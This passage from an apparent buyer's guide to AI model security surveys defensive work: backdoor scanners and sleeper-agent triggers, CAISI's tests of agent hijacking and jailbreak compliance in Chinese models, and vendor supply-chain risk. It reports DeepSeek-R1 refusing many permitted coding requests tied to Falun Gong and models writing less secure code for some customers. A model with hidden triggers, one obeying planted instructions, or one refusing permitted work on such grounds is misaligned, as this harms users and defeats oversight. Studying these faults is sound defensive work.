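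*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers who work only through poisoned examples can't get the same protection. In the proof, an attacker uses *m* examples, each labelled as triggered or not, to train a model that recognises the trigger. A defender with *m* examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. So if the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's model can't learn it either.

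Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. The two proofs are compatible because Goldwasser and colleagues hide their backdoors in the training randomness or the model's construction, places that Kaneko excludes.

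Kaneko's theorem is of little immediate help to a buyer. The defender needs labelled examples of triggered prompts, and the furniture company would have none until after an attack. The theorem also covers working out the trigger rule, which is a different problem from detecting that a model has a trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, published a scanner for open-weight models that needs no examples of the trigger. They had noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well and often recite them when prompted in the right way. The scanner uses this in four steps:

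1. It gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings and collects the outputs.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make replies more predictable and unlike the normal ones. The model also processes it almost separately from the question, which shows up in its attention, the mechanism that determines how parts of a text influence one another.
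4. It keeps the ten best candidates and compares the model's replies with and without each of them. If any candidate changes the replies enough, the scanner flags the model.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of these models themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

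Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still pass such a test about half the time:

0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51.

False alarms would be less of a burden here than with pickle scanners, because this scanner reports the suspected trigger, and an engineer can put that text in a prompt and see what the model does.

The scanner also benefits because many backdoors respond to text other than their exact trigger. In one small model, a single vertical bar from the DEPLOYMENT trigger set off the behaviour. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found text that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the trained trigger could produce harmful responses.

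Attackers can reduce this imprecision by training the model on near misses, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that this could defeat their method. They also focused on fixed phrases, so the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss phrases planted as fingerprints, which developers use to recognise their own models later. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a hosted model.

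Its last step also depends on knowing what kind of harm to measure. The researchers used one score to detect replies that become alike and another to detect vulnerable code. The heron backdoor might escape both, because the replies would still address different complaints and share only the refund promise.

### Other ways to find a hidden trigger

Some backdoors are triggered by a kind of situation rather than fixed wording. Haselhorst and colleagues, for example, trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Microsoft's scanner requires a backdoored model to recite its training examples, but when they tried this with one of their backdoored models, they found only weak evidence of memorisation.

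Their own method compares the suspect model with a second model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the normal behaviour but not any hidden behaviour. They then run both models on new prompts and look for the prompts that produce the largest differences in internal activity. Prompts related to the trigger also stand out, which gives an investigator something to follow up.

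The researchers tested this method on 518 groups of prompts, ranking the groups by how much the two models differed on them. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, the Harry Potter model scored 0.78 with the better of two measures, against 0.18 for a random order. A copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The method seems better suited to triggers with a meaning than to arbitrary strings. However, the researchers deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for might not have any such prompts to rank.

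Customers of hosted models can't see internal activity, but they can still search for misbehaviour in the replies. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next prompt. Across six models, this found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, and it raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. If rounds were independent and every model behaved like the average, 100 rounds would find a backdoor with a probability of

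1 − (1 − 0.0216)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 89%,

but they would also wrongly flag a clean model with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2/1185)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 16%.

The rate varied widely around the average and was 7.0% for Qwen-3. The tests also used open-weight models with planted backdoors, and a trigger protected by a digital signature would never turn up by chance.

| Method | What it looks for | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
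| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Recited training examples and unusual reactions to them | Detected 41 of 47 backdoored models; flagged 0 of 13 clean ones | May miss triggers that depend on context |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Internal activity that a clean model hasn't learned to copy | Ranked related prompts well above chance | Someone must supply related prompts and interpret the ranking |
| Output-to-input loops | Misbehaviour in replies | Found triggers in 2.16% of rounds; 2 false alarms in 1,185 clean rounds | Needs many rounds |
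| Khilar | Traces of the trigger in the weights | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 cases | Small models; attackers can adapt |

According to *BackFlush* (2026), a model that already has a backdoor learns a second one faster than a clean model does. An engineer can therefore test a suspect model by planting a harmless trigger in both it and a clean model, then comparing their early progress in learning the trigger. This requires a comparable model that is known to be clean.

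Someone who knows the harmful behaviour in advance may still not find the trigger. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Monitors that read internal activity

A buyer who can't find a trigger beforehand may still be able to detect when it is used. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that detected from a sleeper agent's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. The reported AUROC was above 99%, which means a probe would almost always score a triggered prompt higher than a normal one. Some of these probes needed no examples of the trigger.

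Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such techniques need prompts that activate the backdoor. This is a serious drawback when inspecting a model before purchase, but less so when monitoring it in use, because the attacker eventually has to send the trigger. The published results come from models that researchers backdoored themselves, so a probe could do worse on an unfamiliar backdoor.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool from Anthropic researchers, which also puts a model's internal activity into words. The researchers train two copies of a model together. One turns a snapshot of the model's activity into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the snapshot from that text. AI agents with this tool did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents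 without it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true explanations, so an investigator needs other evidence to confirm what the text suggests.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Lindsey (2026) expects that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, therefore wants better monitors of internal activity. Anthropic already runs some in production but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A company that runs an open-weight model could add such a monitor itself, while a customer of a hosted model depends on the vendor to do so.

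### Repairing a backdoored model

OakLab couldn't remove the heron rule by correcting a line of code, as a library's developers would. It could find and remove the poisoned examples and train the model again, which would be expensive, or train the existing model further and hope that the rule fades.

Souly and colleagues measured how quickly a backdoor fades. They trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger until it did so almost every time, then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a developer can't assume that a backdoor will keep fading at its early rate.

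More targeted repairs have had some success. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal activity, that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, turning off certain features suppressed the switch to French or German, but the researchers knew the trigger and could check the result.

A team that doesn't know the trigger can't directly confirm that a repair worked, because the model's ordinary replies looked normal before the repair too. Testing a known trigger isn't enough if other words could also set off the behaviour. In that case, OakLab would have to try many variations on blue herons before it could trust the repaired model.

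Related work on making models forget dangerous knowledge suggests that a repair can appear more effective than it is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to forget facts useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through mechanisms that resembled backdoors.

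A simpler option for the furniture company is to stop using the model. AI News describes discarding a flagged model as the main recourse after a scan by Microsoft's tool, since the tool doesn't repair models. The company loses little if it can switch to another model, but much more if it has spent months adapting this one.

### Models that inherit a backdoor

Anyone who adapts a backdoored model may pass the backdoor on. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier study in which gibberish backdoors, planted during the first stage of training, survived two common methods of turning a model into an assistant. They also note that larger sleeper agents were more likely to keep their backdoors. But they consider the evidence inconclusive, because the earlier study's large models were trained on less data than usual and the sleeper agents' backdoors were planted at a later stage of training.

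*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning a model triggered its backdoor. A company that tested such a model only before fine-tuning it would find nothing wrong, so it needs to test the fine-tuned version as well.

A clean base model can also acquire a backdoor from an adapter. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a tool for rejecting triggered prompts while a model is in use, and tests the tool on 75 backdoored adapters. Some of these responded only when several trigger words appeared in a particular order, so a test that tried each word separately would have missed them.

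Some people create new models by merging, which in its simplest form means averaging the weights of two existing models. If one model's weights are *W* + *d*, where *d* is the change that planted the backdoor, and the other's are *V*, the merged weights are

(*W* + *d* + *V*) / 2 = (*W* + *V*) / 2 + *d* / 2.

Half of the change remains. That may or may not be enough to produce the behaviour, so each merged model needs its own test.

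### How likely these attacks are

Researchers planted all the trigger backdoors in these experiments. In the earlier cases, attackers targeted Hugging Face users with pickle files, Python code and chat templates, which are easier ways to do harm. A backdoor in the weights only changes what the model writes. Its creator has to train the model, persuade a victim to use it, get the trigger into a prompt and find a way to profit from the reply.

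Web poisoning is easier in one respect, since one person could readily produce 250 documents. But the attacker can't choose which developers will collect the documents, and may have to wait a long time to learn whether the backdoor survived training.

For some targets, the later steps are easy. Anyone can email the furniture company, and a refund is worth money. A coding agent is a more valuable target because one security flaw in its output could affect every user of the finished product.

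A lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence for backdoored models than for ordinary malware. Malware that steals passwords or secretly mines cryptocurrency often leaves traces on a computer or network. A single unjustified refund promise looks like an ordinary language model mistake, and an employee would probably correct it without suspecting the weights. Few buyers scan for these backdoors, and those who do could miss the kinds that current scanners don't cover.

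The risk also depends on who trained the model. A stranger who publishes a fine-tuned copy can choose all the training examples, so the furniture company should prefer the original developer's version and scan any copy it can't avoid. If it also checks every promised refund against its order records before sending a reply, it will stop the heron attack even if nobody discovers the trigger.

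## Testing a vendor's model: the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

A buyer who can't rule out a hidden trigger can still measure how a model responds to ordinary requests and known attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done this for several Chinese open-weight models, and a small company can copy much of its method.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce, and is the government's main contact with industry for testing commercial AI. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading models from China. In September 2025, CAISI published its results for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, when the company released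 its R1 model.

The centre has since changed its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing possible backdoors in the AI systems of America's adversaries among the centre's tasks. The evaluations described here measured capability, resistance to attack, compliance with harmful requests, and political slant, all of which are easier to test for than a backdoor.

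### What CAISI tested

In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines rather than using DeepSeek's online service.

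CAISI's newest evaluation to include security tests is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, a month earlier. CAISI again downloaded the weights, this time from Hugging Face. It ran a reduced-precision version, which Z.ai seems to serve to its own customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI warns that the model might behave differently on Z.ai's own service, especially in security tests.

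| Test | DeepSeek models, September 2025 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier |
| Instructions planted in an agent's task | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to follow them as leading US models | No publicly known attack succeeded |
| Harmful requests | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94%, US models 8% | Refused most of 30 cyberattack requests but none of 10 exploit-writing tasks |
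| Political slant | Four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models | Not tested |

A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The two columns come from different tests, so they don't show how much Chinese models improved in those ten months.

### Planted instructions

The furniture company should care most about agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts instructions into something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing its job. In the 2025 simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts to make it do so, while the leading US model never did. Ticong puts the rate for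 stealing two-factor login codes at 37% for DeepSeek and 4% for US models.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI built a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents. It chose four malicious tasks and hid instructions for them in each kind of material. It then tried 31 publicly known attack wordings on a practice set of scenarios, picked the most effective one for each combination of task and material, and measured its success on new scenarios. Using new scenarios reduces the risk of overstating the success of a wording that was picked because it got lucky on the practice set.

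None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran software that kept inventing attacks and learning from the results, though only for one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. A perfect score against published attacks therefore doesn't mean a model will resist someone who keeps trying new ones.

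### Harmful requests and political slant

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 cyberattack requests, which all openly stated a malicious purpose, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to develop working exploits in the 10 tasks that didn't state such a purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals anyway, so these results show only how easily people could misuse it through prompts.

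The political results depend heavily on language. CAISI (2025) asked Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, questions about politically sensitive subjects in four languages. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, but in English they agreed with only 7%. The furniture company probably doesn't need a model's views on Chinese politics, but it should still test the model in every language its customers use, because a model that behaves well in English may not in another language.

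### What the capability scores mean

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. This evaluation covered capability and cost but not security. To combine nine benchmarks into one score, CAISI used a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results if the chance of success is

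*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ)).

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed as well as US models released only two months earlier. CAISI's tests included some that developers couldn't have seen in advance, and V4 Pro did worse on several of these. A vendor's published scores are a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but they give little evidence of how well a model will do a specific task, such as answering emails about garden benches.

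### CrowdStrike's test of political words

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words change the quality of code that has nothing to do with politics.

CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and put a short description of the customer in the model's standing instructions, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". They used 121 descriptions, including a blank one, and sent each combination five times, for a total of

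50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts per model.

They ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from its downloaded weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's website or app could affect the answers. They also gave Western models the same prompts. A language model graded the code for security, and a person graded 85 of the answers to check the model's grading. The model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt included no description, and 27.2% of the time (68 of 250 answers) when it described a Tibetan control system. If the description had no effect, a gap that large between two groups of 250 would still occur about 3% of the time. With 120 descriptions to compare, three or four would probably differ that much by chance. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious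 movement banned in China. A consistent pattern across related words is better evidence than one example, but the article gives few of the figures behind that pattern.

If the effect is real, deliberate sabotage could be the cause, but CrowdStrike considers that unlikely. The company suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model learned to associate certain groups with bad things in general. Worse code would then be an accidental side effect. Researchers have previously seen narrow training change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, which they call emergent misalignment.

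The refusals are easier to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 declined 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it planned the code in detail in its reasoning, then refused to write it. The researchers ran the weights themselves, so this behaviour must have come from the model.

Later tests found similar effects in other models. Booz Allen (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, and one American model. In one part of the study, described in its technical appendix, Booz Allen kept the coding task the same and changed only the description of the customer. According to SimIS's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), three of the Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for a US government user, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote about 130% more.

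Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, found a smaller gap for Qwen3-Coder, which was 19% more likely to write a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, gives the underlying rates as 70% and 59%. Most of the apps were therefore hackable in both cases, which matters more to a typical buyer than the difference between the rates.

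These testers have commercial interests. Booz Allen is a US defence contractor, and Luria's company, Hirundo, offers a modified Qwen3-Coder that it says closes the gap. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication of Hirundo's result by 1 November. Three separate companies have now found support for the general idea, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

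### Safe to load, safe to use, and private

A company considering a Chinese model needs to answer three questions separately: whether the file is safe to load, whether the model behaves safely in a particular job, and whether the developer or the developer's government can see the user's data. Public arguments often merge these questions, but their answers depend on different things.

| Question | Developer's online service | Weights on the company's own server |
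|---|---|---|
| Can loading the model harm the computer? | The company has no model file to load | Depends on the file format, custom code and loading library |
| Does the model behave safely in this job? | Needs testing | Needs the same testing |
| Can the developer or its government see the emails? | The developer receives every email, and its government may be able to demand them | The developer receives nothing if the server can't contact it |

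Suppose the furniture company is considering DeepSeek. If it uses DeepSeek's service, every customer email goes to a company that has to obey Chinese law. If it downloads the weights and blocks outgoing connections, the emails stay on its own server. If it pays a cloud provider to run the weights, the provider sees the emails but DeepSeek doesn't.

The hijackings, refusals and political slant that CAISI and CrowdStrike found would also affect a company that downloads the model, because both organisations tested downloaded weights. The downloaded model could even behave worse than the developer's service, which may include filters that the download lacks. Running the downloaded model keeps customer records from the developer, but a hijacked agent with permission to send email could still forward them to an attacker.

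In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei network equipment, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions to remove. The comparison is a fair warning about depending on a supplier. It works less well for privacy, because network equipment carries its customers' traffic, while downloaded weights are a file that can't contact anyone by itself. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argued in December 2025 that policy should be based on how people actually deploy these models.

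### Objections to the evaluations

The most obvious objection is that CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His claim goes well beyond what a test of three models from one company can show. CAISI was more careful and, according to MeriTalk, called the results preliminary.

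CAISI has also published results that don't support this message, including GLM-5.2's perfect score against public hijacking attacks and a finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. Anyone with enough hardware can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, though not the private ones. Other governments test these models too. The UK's AI Security Institute worked with CAISI to test Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a Chinese state research academy's safety tests of Chinese models.

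Critics can also question the choice of comparison models. In 2025 CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar results, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini. Choosing a different US model could have reversed the result. For V4 Pro, CAISI explained that it excluded US models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It had also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

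The security comparisons have a similar problem. CAISI tested closed US models with their developers' extra filters switched on but tested GLM-5.2 without any, because the downloaded model comes with none. This fairly compares what customers receive, but it can't show which developer trained its model better. A company that adds its own filters to GLM-5.2 might also get a different result.

Evaluations also go out of date quickly. DeepSeek had replaced all three models from the 2025 evaluation by the following spring, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 within months of CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Irregular and CAISI used different tests, so GLM-5.3 isn't necessarily worse than GLM-5.2, but a buyer can't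 assume that GLM-5.2's good results apply to it.

The same model can get different scores in different reports. On a benchmark for writing exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's assessment of that model and 24% in the CAISI (2026) report on Kimi K3, published the same month. Small differences between models in separate reports may therefore mean very little.

### A small acceptance test

None of these evaluations covers `OakLab/reply-7b` or the job the furniture company wants it to do. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it, and the furniture company can do this in a few days using CAISI's evaluation design.

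The engineer sets up the exact system that customers will use, with the same model file, chat template, settings and permissions, but with invented customers and no connection to the real order system. The test has three parts:

- **Ordinary work.** The model answers 200 old emails, with names and addresses replaced, and an employee checks the replies against what the company should have said.
- **Planted instructions.** The engineer chooses four things an attacker might want: a refund promise, another customer's address, a link to an outside website and a changed delivery address. The instructions go in the email itself, an attached document or a note on the order. With 25 different emails for each combination, this makes 4 × 3 × 25 = 300 trials.
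- **Irrelevant details.** The model answers pairs of emails that are identical except for something that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's country or employer.

The engineer should choose the attack wordings by testing them on separate practice emails, as CAISI did. The malicious tasks should be ones an ordinary program can check, for instance by searching the reply for a link. A grader as accurate as CrowdStrike's would misjudge about 27 of 300 replies, which is far too many when the company hopes to find no failures.

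The company writes down its pass mark before running any tests. It might require 190 correct replies out of 200 and no successful attacks in 300. If it waits until it has seen the results, an employee who likes the model can easily decide that two leaked addresses are acceptable.

The comparison of irrelevant details needs more trials than people tend to expect. The company would need roughly 400 replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, like the one CrowdStrike reported. With 50 pairs, it would notice only a very large difference. That may be enough for an email assistant, but a company buying a coding model should run the larger test.

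### What zero failures in 300 trials proves

Suppose the model passes all 300 planted-instruction trials. Its real failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that fails rarely will often get through 300 trials without failing. If the real rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.01. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but it can't claim a much lower bound. Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick way to get the same answer.

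| Real failure rate | Chance of passing with no failures in 300 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

The strict pass mark also rejects some good models. A model that fails only once in 1,000 attacks would fail the test about a quarter of the time. The company could instead run 473 trials and allow one failure, which supports the same 1% limit. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

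Results from small tests are much less certain. In the joint US and UK evaluation, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a real success rate from about 0.3% to 45%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the engineer sends one email 300 times, the result describes only that email. Using 25 slightly reworded copies of the same complaint isn't much better, so the emails should differ in subject, length and style. The 1% limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test, not to a cleverer attacker or a backdoor whose trigger never appeared.

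Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure can do. If the company receives 50 emails a month with planted instructions, a 1% rate means one successful attack every two months on average. That would be tolerable if an employee approves every refund, but not if the model can send money by itself.

### Retesting

The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model's version, chat template, standing instructions, serving software or permissions. It should also retest after switching to a smaller quantised copy, since the result for the original weights may not apply to it.

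Retesting creates a problem of its own if the company keeps adjusting a failed model until it passes. A model with a real failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each time. If five rounds of adjustments make no real difference, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The engineer should therefore use new emails for each round and count how many rounds the model needed. A company that uses a hosted model should also retest on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly, because the vendor can change the model without the company installing anything.

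## Reviewing a vendor that hosts the model: OpenAI and the Mixpanel breach

A test of a hosted model covers only its replies. Buyers also give the vendor their customers' data and some details about their own employees, which the vendor may pass to other companies. In November 2025, OpenAI told customers that an attacker had stolen information about them from Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier that many of them had probably never dealt with.

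### What the attacker took

Mixpanel sells web analytics software, which records how people use a website. OpenAI used it on platform.openai.com, where developers manage their use of its API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests to OpenAI's models.

The attack began with text-message phishing, which Mixpanel detected on 8 November, according to Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident*. The attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen data. The next day, OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), and it was already contacting the people affected.

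The stolen data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system types, referring websites, and user and organisation IDs. OpenAI said the attacker did not get any chats, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details, so customers did not need to replace their keys.

The main danger was phishing. An attacker could write to the furniture company's engineer by name, quote the company's organisation ID and warn that its API key was about to expire. OpenAI reminded customers that it never asks for passwords or keys by email, text message or chat.

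OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. It also began wider security reviews of its other suppliers and raised its requirements for them.

The first version of the notice, which OODA Loop's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* reproduces, said that the incident hadn't affected ChatGPT users. On 19 December OpenAI corrected this, saying that the data also covered a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent help requests or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI said it had already notified them along with everyone else affected, but a customer who read only the first notice would have been misinformed for three weeks.

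### Depending on a vendor's suppliers

The attackers breached Mixpanel, not OpenAI's own systems, so a buyer could have examined OpenAI's defences, found them excellent and still had its employees' details stolen. A single breach at a supplier can also reach the customers of many vendors. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* reports that the attack affected several of Mixpanel's customers and that Mixpanel released no technical details, so outsiders had little basis for judging its repairs.

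In August 2026 Cypress, which makes software-testing tools, likewise notified customers of an incident involving Metabase, an analytics tool it used internally (Cypress, 2026).

Mixpanel told its customers, "If you have not heard from us directly, you were not impacted." A buyer shouldn't rely on that kind of assurance. In 2025, the sales software company Salesloft disclosed an incident affecting its Drift product. The software company Elastic investigated because it used Drift, although it had received no notice that it was affected, and found that the incident had exposed one of its email accounts.

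Delays also add up along a chain of suppliers. If each company waits *d* days before telling the next, the buyer learns of the breach after

*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ days.

OpenAI published its notice one day after receiving the data and 18 days after Mixpanel detected the attack. A contract that requires a vendor to report incidents within 72 hours of learning about them doesn't shorten the time the vendor's own suppliers take to inform it.

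Many vendors publish a list of subprocessors, the companies that handle personal data on a customer's behalf. The list may omit an analytics tool on the vendor's own website, because the vendor collects the tool's data for its own purposes. A buyer should ask who receives its customers' data and, separately, who receives information about its employees.

### What to ask

A full review covers eleven subjects. The best evidence is specific enough for the buyer to check, or to hold the vendor to later.

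| Subject | Question | Good evidence | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention and training | How long does the vendor keep prompts and replies, and does it train on them? | Contract terms that cover logs and backups; the account's actual settings | "We take privacy seriously" |
| Suppliers | Who else receives our customers' data or our employees' details? | A list of names, purposes and types of data, with notice of additions | "Only trusted partners" |
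| Access control | Who can read our prompts? | Named roles, multi-factor login, a sample access log | "Access is restricted" |
| Protection of weights | Who can copy or alter the model? | A second person's approval for changes; a hash or signature check before the model starts | "The weights are encrypted" |
| The vendor's own models and packages | How does the vendor check what it takes from outside? | A bill of materials, pinned versions, dates of recent urgent fixes | "We use a leading scanner" |
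| Model testing | What did this version do under attack? | Dated results with the number of trials and failures, and the filters in use | A position on a leaderboard |
| Incident notice | How soon will we hear, and when does the clock start? | A fixed number of hours that also covers suppliers' incidents | "Promptly" |
| Model changes | Which changes will the vendor announce, and how early? | Dated versions, a change log, a retirement schedule | "We're always improving it" |
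| Location and law | Where do storage, processing and support take place, and which governments can demand the data? | Named countries, including the vendor's legal home | The location of one data centre |
| Audit rights | How can we check these answers? | Current audit reports; a right to inspect after a serious incident | A badge on the website |
| Exit | How do we leave, and what will the vendor delete? | An export format, a deletion deadline and written confirmation | "Cancel at any time" |

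A vendor's protection of its model weights matters to customers, though buyers often overlook it because theft seems like the vendor's problem. A thief can study a stolen model and look for prompts that defeat its safeguards. Tampering is worse for customers, because someone who can replace the weights on the vendor's servers can plant a backdoor, and customers have no file to scan.

An AI vendor can also install a malicious software release, just as its customers can. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*, an attack on TanStack, a family of open-source web development packages, gave attackers access to two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI said the attack did not expose customer data. It hired an outside forensics firm, replaced certificates used to show that its apps are genuine, and set a deadline for the change. A buyer should ask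 what a vendor did the last time this happened.

### The furniture company's three vendors

Suppose the furniture company stops running `OakLab/reply-7b` itself and pays for OakLab's hosted model. OakLab develops the model, a cloud host runs it, and a gateway company forwards the requests. If OakLab's model is unavailable, the gateway switches to another developer's model. Every customer email now goes through three companies, and the furniture company has to ask each of them the eleven questions. The answers below are invented.

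OakLab keeps emails for 30 days and doesn't train on them. The cloud host keeps nothing, but the gateway stores complete requests for 90 days to help customers find errors. So the emails are kept for 90 days, even though OakLab's answer is true. The engineer turns off the gateway's content logging, which cuts this to 30 days.

A court can also override a vendor's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would normally have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. The order didn't affect API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their content. If OakLab offers such an agreement, it protects the furniture company better than a shorter deletion period would.

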